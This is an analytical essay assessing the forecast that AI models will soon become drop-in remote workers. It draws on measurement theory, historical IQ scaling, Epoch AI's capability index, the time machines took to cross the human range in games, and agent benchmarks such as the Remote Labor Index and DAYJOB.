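I find it convincing that one number can rank most models reasonably well, but this doesn't imply that they develop as children do. In an invented example, three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a PhD-level exam, and 5, 10 and 15 on a test for toddlers. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet all three do far better on the PhD exam than on the toddler test, which no child does. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so it leaves out how hard each test is for a person, which a developmental scale needs to include.

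Across the models that Li and colleagues tested, performance on 10 of the 12 childhood abilities predicted scores on most public benchmarks fairly well. Yet the models did badly on several of the abilities that children master first.

The scores also rise together because models differ in age, computation and quality of training data, and a newer, more expensive model is better at most things its makers care about. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Such a factor might mostly reflect how much was invested in each model. The human general factor usually comes from comparing people of similar ages, so it describes how adults differ from one another, not how children develop.

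The results also depend on the choice of tests. Most benchmarks in these studies consisted of written questions of a kind that labs were already trying to improve on. Newer kinds of test can separate models that score alike on older ones. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small (from the American company Thinking Machines) have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scores 72% and Inkling under 3%. Differences in setup could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

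### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a human profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) also compare AI with people, but they test ten areas of ability separately instead of using a single developmental scale. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed through decades of factor analysis, and the tests are adapted from ones designed for people. Each area is worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

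| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's from two years earlier, but the gains were uneven. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which every toddler does all day. Scores for three of the ten abilities didn't change at all. Neither model's scores resemble those of a child at any stage, and the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 doesn't resemble a five-year-old growing into a ten-year-old.

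Adding up the ten scores hides the zero for memory storage. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection, that an average lets exceptional ability in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. A future model could score 90 out of 100 without being able to store memories. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have got zero.

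How much that zero matters depends on the job. Models can keep notes, search old files and hold very long documents in their context, and an employer may not care whether the memory is in the model or in a folder. Reynolds calls such methods a way to fake persistence, which I think is too harsh, since people also write things down. But the methods are an imperfect substitute for memory in the model. GPT-6 Astra lost more than a third of its score on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes, and those games take a person about 20 minutes at most, while some research projects take months.

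### What sets the order for models

Children everywhere learn to follow a moving object before they learn algebra, and their parents can't change that order. For models, the order depends on what the training data covers and what a computer can check. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models do well where the underlying model already knows the field and where training can use an exact test of correctness, as in programming. Which fields models improve in next therefore depends largely on where companies think data and automatic checks are worth paying for. Models can keep failing a test for six-year-olds just because nobody has worked on it, and then pass it within months once somebody does.

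Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. He also believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more, but it gives priority to automating AI research. Aschenbrenner's school stages therefore give no reason to expect that models at a high-schooler's level will next reach a researcher's. But his forecast could still come true, because the labs are aiming at AI research directly, and their models might become good at it before they can do everything a high-schooler can.

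In the same essay, Pachocki calls machine intelligence "not directly comparable to human intelligence", but he argues that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, because it only has to surpass enough of them. If development continues on its current path, he expects the systems of the next few years to bring further jumps "of equal or larger magnitude". He is helping to build those systems, which gives him unusual access and a reason to believe in them. Still, the essay is mostly a plea for caution and for slowing down where safety requires it.

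Pachocki's version of the forecast could be right even if models don't develop in the order children do. A system doesn't need to count hidden blocks to run experiments on language models, but it probably does need to keep track of a project for weeks and notice when a result makes no sense. Which abilities count as "enough" depends on what an AI researcher's work consists of, and we can't work that out from a school stage.

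## What "a jump of the same size" can mean

"A jump of the same size" is easy to define for inputs. If effective compute grew by a factor of 100,000 between GPT-2 and GPT-4, a second jump of the same size is another factor of 100,000. But step 4 of Aschenbrenner's argument is about ability. He treats the jump from high-schooler to expert as no bigger than the jump from preschooler to high-schooler, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

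### Scales that rank and scales that measure

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its members argued for seven years without agreeing. Their test case was a loudness scale developed by Stevens, an American psychologist. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) concluded that the disagreement was about what "measurement" means. He sorted scales into four types, two of which matter here.

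An ordinal scale only ranks things. A classic example is the hardness of minerals. Diamond has a hardness of 10, corundum 9 and topaz 8 because each can scratch the next, but this doesn't show that the two gaps are equal. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. The liquid in a thermometer expands as much between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius as between 20 and 30, and the two differences are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86.

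By Stevens's test, a scale isn't an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares all its numbers. Suppose we number the preschooler 1, the high-schooler 2 and the expert 3. Squaring gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the order but turns two equal steps into steps of 3 and 5. Nothing we know about children or experts favours one set of numbers over the other. Using ages in years doesn't help, because ability needn't grow by the same amount each year.

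Jumps in effective compute can be compared in size when they are counted in orders of magnitude (OOMs), because each one is a factor of ten. The problem is treating equal steps in compute as equal steps on a scale that only ranks models.

Statisticians have argued about Stevens's types ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using them as a guide to designing statistical software. Stevens himself thought most of the scales that psychologists used were ordinal, but he accepted that treating them as interval scales often led to useful results. So his types don't by themselves rule out treating school stages as equal steps, as Aschenbrenner does. But psychologists could check over many studies whether the shortcut worked, and there has been only one jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

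### Three curves through the same two points

An invented example shows how much depends on the spacing. It uses an ability scale with a preschooler at 20, a high-schooler at 60, a new graduate at 75, a working researcher at 90 and the best researcher alive at 100. If x is the number of OOMs of effective compute added since GPT-2, then GPT-2 is at 0, GPT-4 is at 5 and the next model is at 10. The table gives three ways ability might grow with x.

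| Curve | Formula | GPT-2 (x = 0) | GPT-3 (x = 2) | GPT-4 (x = 5) | Next model (x = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 20 + 40 × √(x/5) | 20 | 45 | 60 | 77 |
| Steady | 20 + 8x | 20 | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Accelerating | 20 × 3^(x/5) | 20 | 31 | 60 | 180 |

All three curves fit GPT-2 and GPT-4 exactly. After the same second jump in effective compute, the model would be slightly better than a new graduate on the slowing curve, as good as the best researcher alive on the steady curve, and far better than any person on the accelerating curve.

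GPT-3 came about 2 OOMs after GPT-2, but we can't use it to choose between the curves. They put it at 45, 36 and 31, so we would need to place an elementary schooler on the scale to within a few points, and school stages are too coarse for that.

Renumbering the scale would turn any of these curves into a straight line, but it would also move the researcher's mark, so the model would be no closer to doing a researcher's work.

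This matters for Aschenbrenner's "straight lines on a graph". In a footnote, Situational Awareness acknowledges that finding a consistent trend in benchmark results is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". The smooth trend in OpenAI's coding results, for example, comes from averaging the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose one model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the next once in 100, and a third every time. The two gains are equal on the logarithmic scale, but a user would hardly notice the first and would be very pleased with the second.

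The trend still helps predict the next pass rate, and a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts may be closer to reliable success than you would guess from its ordinary score. But the trend doesn't show at what point a model becomes able to work as a researcher.

### A child growing up at three times the normal speed

Aschenbrenner remarks that AI is developing at about three times the pace of a child. Going from age 4 to age 17 in four years is 3.25 times the normal pace, and another four years at that pace would bring the equivalent age to 30. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so at this rate the equivalent age would now be about 29.

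The average 30-year-old isn't a researcher in any field, even though 30 is old enough to be one. Nearly every preschooler who goes to school becomes a high-schooler, but a high-schooler usually has to get through several rounds of selection and many years of training to become an AI researcher, and most smart high-schoolers end up doing something else.

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a *smart* high-schooler. An average preschooler doesn't become a smart high-schooler just by getting older, so the first jump also includes a rise in ability relative to others of the same age. It is unclear how much of that rise the second jump is supposed to repeat.

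In Aschenbrenner's favour, selection may be much less of an obstacle for models. A company needs only one model that is a good researcher, because it can then run as many copies as its computers allow. The company also chooses what the model practises. A teenager's poor odds of becoming a researcher therefore don't apply to models. But if selection and training work so differently for models, we also can't use children's development to estimate how likely a model is to succeed.

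### What psychologists found when they measured adults in years

Psychologists once used ages as a scale of intelligence too. Before that, Francis Galton had tried to measure intelligence by the sharpness of people's senses (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level*). Sharpness of the senses is fairly easy to measure, but it is the wrong thing to measure. The French psychologist Alfred Binet pointed out that Helen Keller was very intelligent despite being blind and deaf.

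In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), Binet wanted to identify schoolchildren who needed special schools. He gave each child a series of short tests in order of difficulty. The easiest was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and a slightly harder one was to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood. He then compared the child's results with those of ordinary children to see how many years ahead or behind the child was.

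Binet wrote that the scale gave "a classification, a hierarchy" and couldn't measure intelligence as one measures a surface, although the ranking was good enough for practical purposes. He also refused to use it for predictions, even about children he had examined himself, and said he was concerned only with the child's present state. Step 4 uses the same kind of scale to make a forecast.

The German psychologist William Stern was less cautious. In 1912 he proposed dividing a child's mental age by their actual age, so an eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old would have a quotient of 10/8, or 1.25. This was the original intelligence quotient, or IQ. It works reasonably well as long as the average score keeps rising with age.

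In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone explained why mental age fails for adults. On the tests of the time, 40-year-olds did no better on average than 16-year-olds. If a mental age of 40 means performing like the average 40-year-old, it is the same as a mental age of 16 or any age in between. Thurstone also considered defining mental age as the average age of everyone who gets a particular score. For adult scores, that average depends on how many people of each age the tester includes. He concluded that mental ages "become nonsense when applied to adults" and wanted to replace them with percentiles, such as doing better than 70% of people of the same age.

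By the usual definition, GPT-4 already has no mental age on the SAT, because there is probably no age at which the average person would match its score. "Smart high-schooler" is closer to one of Thurstone's percentiles, and "PhD-level" describes a qualification that few people of any age have. Aschenbrenner's scale starts with ages, adds a percentile and ends with a qualification, so it has no single unit in which the two jumps could be equal.

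Percentiles alone wouldn't solve the problem. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 51st is a small improvement, while moving from the 99th to the 100th could mean going from a good student to a world champion.

Thurstone's *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* calculated distances from the test results of 3,000 London schoolchildren by assuming that ability at each age follows a bell curve. For example, 39.1% of seven-year-olds got Question 40 right, which puts its difficulty 0.28 standard deviations above their average ability (a standard deviation measures how spread out a group is). Among eight-year-olds, 68.2% got it right, which puts it 0.47 standard deviations below their average. If both groups are equally spread out, the eight-year-olds' average is 0.28 + 0.47 = 0.75 standard deviations above the seven-year-olds'. Thurstone combined many questions, allowed the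 spread to change with age, and linked each age to the next from 3 to 14.

Measured this way, ability was growing as quickly at 14 as at 9. Thurstone suspected that growth seemed to stop at around 16 only because the tests lacked questions that older people answered better. He believed that the average man of 40 was more intelligent than the average boy of 20, but he had no test that could show it. Placing an expert on such a scale requires questions that experts can answer and smart high-schoolers can't.

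### Equal steps on an index of AI ability

Epoch AI's index, on which GPT-5 has 150, applies a similar method to models and benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the mathematics, using different numbering. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which controls how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. The predicted score is

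score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit better is predicted to get 73%, two units better 88%, and three units better 95%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by computer until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they didn't take the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

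Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predictions unchanged. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. In form, this is an interval scale as Stevens defined it.

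Its equal steps come from the choice of formula, so it is harder to say whether they are equal in any deeper sense. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the second rise about two-thirds as big as the first. The two versions fitted the data about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores, so the data don't show which steps are equal.

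The index also doesn't match people's impressions. In a version of the analysis that includes older models, an early GPT-3 model scores 1.01, GPT-4 scores 1.62 and GPT-5 scores 2.61. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more than one and a half times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had got used to the improvements because many models were released in between. They also warn that the scores for older models are especially unreliable.

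The list of GPT models on this scale doesn't go back to GPT-2, so the size of the first jump, and the date when an equal second jump would end, depend on a guess about GPT-2. If GPT-2 was as far below GPT-3 as GPT-3 was below GPT-4, the first jump was about 1.2 units, and an equal second jump would end at 2.8. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so they would have reached that level in early 2026, when no company had a system that could do an AI researcher's whole job. If the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the second jump would end a year later, in early 2027.

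The scale also has no point that corresponds to a researcher. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means, or which tasks a future system could do if it were two GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps better than today's best. They try to address this by linking the index to the length of tasks that models can complete, an independent measure that has its own problems.

Giving the 38 benchmarks to AI researchers wouldn't reliably place them on the scale, because the formula doesn't fit people's scores. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, scientists from other fields barely beat random guessing after half an hour with Google. On SimpleBench, another of the 38, people with no special training did better than the leading models of 2024. A good AI researcher could therefore score below GPT-4 on one benchmark and above much newer models on another. A model with the same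 average score as the researcher might be unable to do the researcher's job.

The index is meant to compare models, and it does so well, partly because benchmark scores are highly correlated. But its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. As Ho and colleagues say, benchmarks in general often lack realism and leave out much of the work that people get paid for.

### How far is it from an ordinary person to an expert?

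Step 4 might not need an exact scale. If the gap between a smart high-schooler and a researcher is small compared with the distance models have already covered, almost any large improvement will be enough. In the invented example, lowering the researcher's mark from 90 to 65 puts it below the next model on all three curves, including the slowing one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known argument for a narrow human range in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He says that people picture a scale of intelligence running from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with other humans. His own scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee and continues far beyond humans, and it puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which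 was the genius. When Yudkowsky showed a diagram of this scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

If Yudkowsky is right, a model that has gone from barely coherent sentences to passing high-school exams has already covered most of the distance to expert level, and a second jump could take it past every human expert. This is the best defence of step 4, and it doesn't assume that school stages are equally spaced. But Yudkowsky is comparing brain designs, and two people with very similar brains can perform very differently. His comparison therefore doesn't establish how many OOMs separate a high-schooler's performance from an expert's, which is what Aschenbrenner needs to know.

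The history of computers playing games suggests that the range of human ability can be wide. The table shows how long machines took to cross it in several tasks.

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | human beginner, 1957 | better than any human, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | human beginner, before 1987 | better than any human, 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | human beginner, 1998 | better than any human, 2018 | about 21 years |
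| Recognising images | untrained human | trained human | 3 years |

The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The first complete chess program seems to have already played at beginner level, so almost all progress from there to the level of the best human took place within the human range. The early ratings are uncertain because they come from a chart without sources. The dates for Go come from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and those for StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, come from Korzekwa (2020). The figure for images is from AI Impacts (2020).

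Measuring the distance in years exaggerates it, because computing power grew much more slowly in those decades than it does in AI training now. Situational Awareness puts growth under Moore's law, the long-run trend in chips, at 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. At that rate, computing power grew by about 5 to 7 OOMs over the 49 years, before counting any improvement in chess algorithms. Aschenbrenner's second jump totals 3 to 6 OOMs, including algorithms, so a jump of that size might not have taken a chess program from beginner to champion.

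The second jump doesn't have to do that much for step 4 to hold, since GPT-4 was already better than a beginner and an automated researcher needn't be the best in the world. A fairer comparison in chess would be going from an average player, rated about 1500, to a professional, rated about 2200. The best machine's rating rose from about 800 to 2902 in those 49 years, an average of 43 points a year. At that rate, the 700 points would take 16 years, or roughly 2 OOMs of computing power. If better algorithms contributed as much again, the total would be about 4 OOMs, which is less than Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 for the second jump but more than the bottom of his range. These figures are very rough, and chess isn't AI research, but they make step 4 look plausible, though far from certain.

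Recent models have crossed the human range much faster on exams. On the MATH benchmark, a doctoral student got about 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. On many standardised tests, GPT-3.5 scored well below the median person, and GPT-4, released less than a year later, scored near the top. GPT-3.5 got a D on Bryan Caplan's economics midterm, and GPT-4 later got an A. Models also mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games within months.

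These cases support Yudkowsky's view, at least for short tasks with answers that are easy to check. They also suggest that the range is narrower where people differ mainly in what they have studied. A doctoral student knows far more chemistry than a high-schooler from years of reading, and a model can do that reading in training. But chess players also study for years, and computers took decades to cross the range in chess, so this can't be the full explanation.

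Alexander, in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing until Grace's figures pointed the other way, and then looked for ways to reconcile them. One possibility is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even small differences among us are large in absolute terms. Alexander compares this to the difference in size between two kinds of blue whale, which is greater than the difference between a bacterium and an elephant. That is true in tonnes, but in OOMs the whales are less than one apart and the bacterium and the elephant are more than 15 apart. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter might have had a similar disagreement about units, since neither the diagram nor Hofstadter's objection included one.

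Alexander's other suggestion, which bears more directly on jobs, is that a machine may spend years at an apparently human level because it is superhuman at some parts of a task and very poor at others. When he was writing, self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and didn't get lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. They seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. Such a car can't be allowed to drive alone until it improves at the things it does badly, however fast its reflexes become. If AI research is like driving in this respect, how far models are from automating it depends on whichever necessary part of the job they do worst.

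## From expert chatbot to drop-in remote worker

A chatbot with expert knowledge can answer an accountant's questions but may still be unable to do the accountant's job. Someone has to decide what to ask, find the right figures, notice when an answer doesn't fit, and turn the answers into finished accounts. Step 5 of Aschenbrenner's argument is that unhobbling will let the model do all of this itself. A company could then use the model as a drop-in remote worker without redesigning the job.

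Some existing products come closer to a drop-in remote worker than a chatbot does. A coding assistant can write and test whole programs, but a programmer usually chooses the tasks and decides whether to accept the results. A company can also rebuild a process around an agent. An insurer might put every claim into the same format, give the agent a short list of possible decisions, and send unusual claims to a person. That could save a lot of labour, but the people who redesigned the process did part of the job by removing the parts the agent couldn't handle.

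In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses this distinction to argue that the economic value of AI could jump. He writes that agents short of a drop-in worker take a lot of tedious effort to fit into a business, while a drop-in worker would take very little, so it might arrive before companies had got much out of its predecessors. If he is right, neither slow economic effects in 2026 nor strong sales of coding assistants are evidence about whether a drop-in worker will arrive in 2027.

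The gap between expert skill and the ability to do a whole job remained in November 2026, when Mollick (2026) assessed Anthropic's newest model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He called it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but added that this standard leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### The three missing ingredients

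The first ingredient is background knowledge about the employer. Aschenbrenner called the lack of this knowledge the "onboarding problem" and expected very long contexts to solve it, since a model could then read everything a new employee reads.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model got roughly the background a new hire would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch considers a task ready to automate only when a model meets 100% of the criteria.

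Giving a model the background is now fairly easy, but models don't always use it well. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart with far too much information, whereas Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

The standard is hard to meet, because people's first drafts often need revision too. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and removing tasks that models can do keeps the average down. (Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work.) But newer models didn't meet the standard either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met it.

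The second ingredient is the ability to work coherently for a long time. Aschenbrenner converts tokens into working time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

| Tokens a model can use well | Equivalent time for a person | Extra computation compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
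| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

The table converts tokens to working time at 100 tokens a minute, so an hour of thought takes 6,000 tokens, a workweek takes 240,000, and three months take about 3 million. But it doesn't show how much the work improves with more tokens. Aschenbrenner relies on results from the board game Hex to estimate this. If the same trade-off held, the table's four OOMs of extra tokens would help about as much as three OOMs of extra training compute.

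In Hex, a program can play out a possible move and see who wins, so more computation tends to find better moves. An analyst who starts with a wrong figure gets no such feedback, and another week of thought may only produce a longer, more consistent report based on the same figure. The exchange rate from Hex should therefore hold best where a model can check its work as it goes, such as in programming with good automatic tests, and worst where errors first come to light when a client complains.

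Models have nonetheless progressed well beyond a few minutes of useful thought. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, during which responsibilities changed and the models had to follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the others completed fewer than 20%.

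Aschenbrenner thought the last ingredient, using a computer as a person does, was the most straightforward. One measure of progress is Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that a model plays by looking at the screen and clicking. Mantell and Stewart report that over six months in 2026, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. In tests on freelance work, models have had more trouble with professional software than with the game at its basic difficulty.

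### Telling a hobble from a missing ability

Whenever a model fails at a task, Aschenbrenner can reply that it is intelligent enough to succeed but is hobbled. Critics object that no failure could then count against his view, since nobody can test a hypothetical unhobbled GPT-4.

The objection undermines the "smart high-schooler" label but not the forecast, which we can check at the end of 2027 by seeing whether a drop-in remote worker exists. Until then, we need some way to tell whether a particular weakness is a hobble.

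A reasonable test is whether the weakness can be removed by a modest fix, meaning one that costs little compared with training the model. If several such fixes fail and only a much stronger model removes the weakness, the older model lacked the ability.

Reasoning passes this test. Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024 that a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for success, might teach it to plan and to correct its own errors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example, using a base model it had already trained and problems with checkable answers. The model began to write out long chains of reasoning and go back over its mistakes. Its score on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%, and the extra training cost a small fraction of what the base model had cost.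 This is good evidence of a hobble, especially since the model could already solve some of the problems before the extra training.

Learning on the job is harder to classify. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models' inability to do it was the main obstacle to their doing most white-collar work. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce the podcast, for example by rewriting transcripts and picking out clips. The models did these tasks tolerably but didn't get better at them. A human editor who started at the same level would have learned from corrections and gradually worked out what the audience liked. Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. A beginner couldn't play well at the first attempt just by reading notes,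 however good they were.

Aschenbrenner counted the lack of long-term memory as a hobble, and modest fixes have partly solved it. An agent can keep notes on a client, and when a long task fills up its context, it can summarise the earlier part and continue from there. These methods work well for facts and instructions but, as Patel's saxophone comparison suggests, less well for skills.

Researchers have also tried the more direct approach of changing the model's parameters as it learns. In 2025 Zweiger and colleagues at MIT trained a model to turn a passage into its own study material and then update itself on that material. Afterwards it could answer more questions about the passage without seeing it. But as it took in new passages, it forgot some of what it had learned from earlier ones, which would be a serious problem in a job that requires remembering existing clients while taking on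 new ones.

By the test above, the inability to remember facts at work was mostly a hobble. Getting better with practice still looks like a missing ability, but companies may be able to do without it if each new model is already good at the job when it is released. Patel guessed in 2025 that models would match people at learning on the job in about 2032, and has since brought forward his wider forecasts for AI. Tests of agents at work generally start each task afresh, so they don't measure whether an agent is better at a job in its third month than in its first.

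### Would a client pay for it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on projects, most of which people had already been paid to do. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable ones and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. The professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project. The average was 28.9 hours because a few projects took more than 100. The median price was $200.

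An agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

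In October 2025 Manus, the best agent on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, successfully completed 2.5% of projects. Of the failed projects, about 46% had amateurish work and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. Around 18% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way.

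The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The best score had risen more than sixfold in less than a year, but Fable 5 still failed five projects in six. When it had to redesign an engagement ring around a new stone, its pictures were much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a renovated bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block.

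The newer agents also had a better setup. Each had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. A second agent acted as a demanding client, sending work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. These changes are unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's sense, and the center found that adding the second agent improved results. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 with much the same software, so a large part of the gain came from a better model.

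This counts against Aschenbrenner's view that a drop-in remote worker might not need a base model much better than GPT-4. By mid-2026, agents ran on models far stronger than GPT-4 and had a desktop, a day to work and a critic, but most of their freelance work was still unacceptable. Step 5 depends more on step 4 than he expected.

The agents' success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. If staying coherent over a long period were the main obstacle, we would expect the rate to fall. The agents failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety considers operating professional software one of the agents' weakest skills, so using a computer, the ingredient Aschenbrenner found most straightforward, may have held them back more than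 the need for months of thought.

The index isn't a fair sample of remote jobs, and its biases run in both directions. It includes a lot of visual design, which most office workers never do, but leaves out work whose results take a long time to appear and projects that require dealing with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and conclude that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could do a whole profession.

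### When the request leaves out the problem

Unlike clients on Upwork, colleagues often ask for work without writing a brief. In one task from a test called DAYJOB, a colleague is about to send a new client the first reports on an investment fund and asks whether anything should stop them from going out. There are 13 files to look through. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. A good answer must point out this error and recommend holding the reports back, without flagging correct prices.

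For *DAYJOB*, Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) collected 130 tasks like this from healthcare and finance. They estimate that the tasks would take a professional about 14 to 17 hours on average. Each task has a list of criteria, typically around 50, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best: 24.7% of its attempts passed in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. Half of the 30 model configurations passed no more than 0.6% in healthcare. A Claude model graded the attempts, so Opus's lead deserves a little caution.

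Opus 5.5's results rise to 62.4% and 58.3% if a report only has to meet 90% of the criteria. Those scores make the model look much more employable, but all criteria count equally, so a report can meet 90% of them and still fail the most important one. For instance, the model can find the $26 million error but then let the reports go out too soon.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index would probably also be higher now than in July. On DAYJOB, Fable 5 succeeded in 5.6% of its healthcare attempts and 9.0% of its finance attempts, far below the newer Opus 5.5.

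Agents score much better when somebody has explained the task properly. OpenAI's GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. Mazeika and colleagues described models as close to human level on it in 2025, when the best agent on their own index scored 2.5%. Finley and colleagues found that requests in GDPval's public set average 337 words and that three-quarters of its tasks come with at most one file. Requests in DAYJOB average 49 words for healthcare and 81 for finance. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the request left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem.

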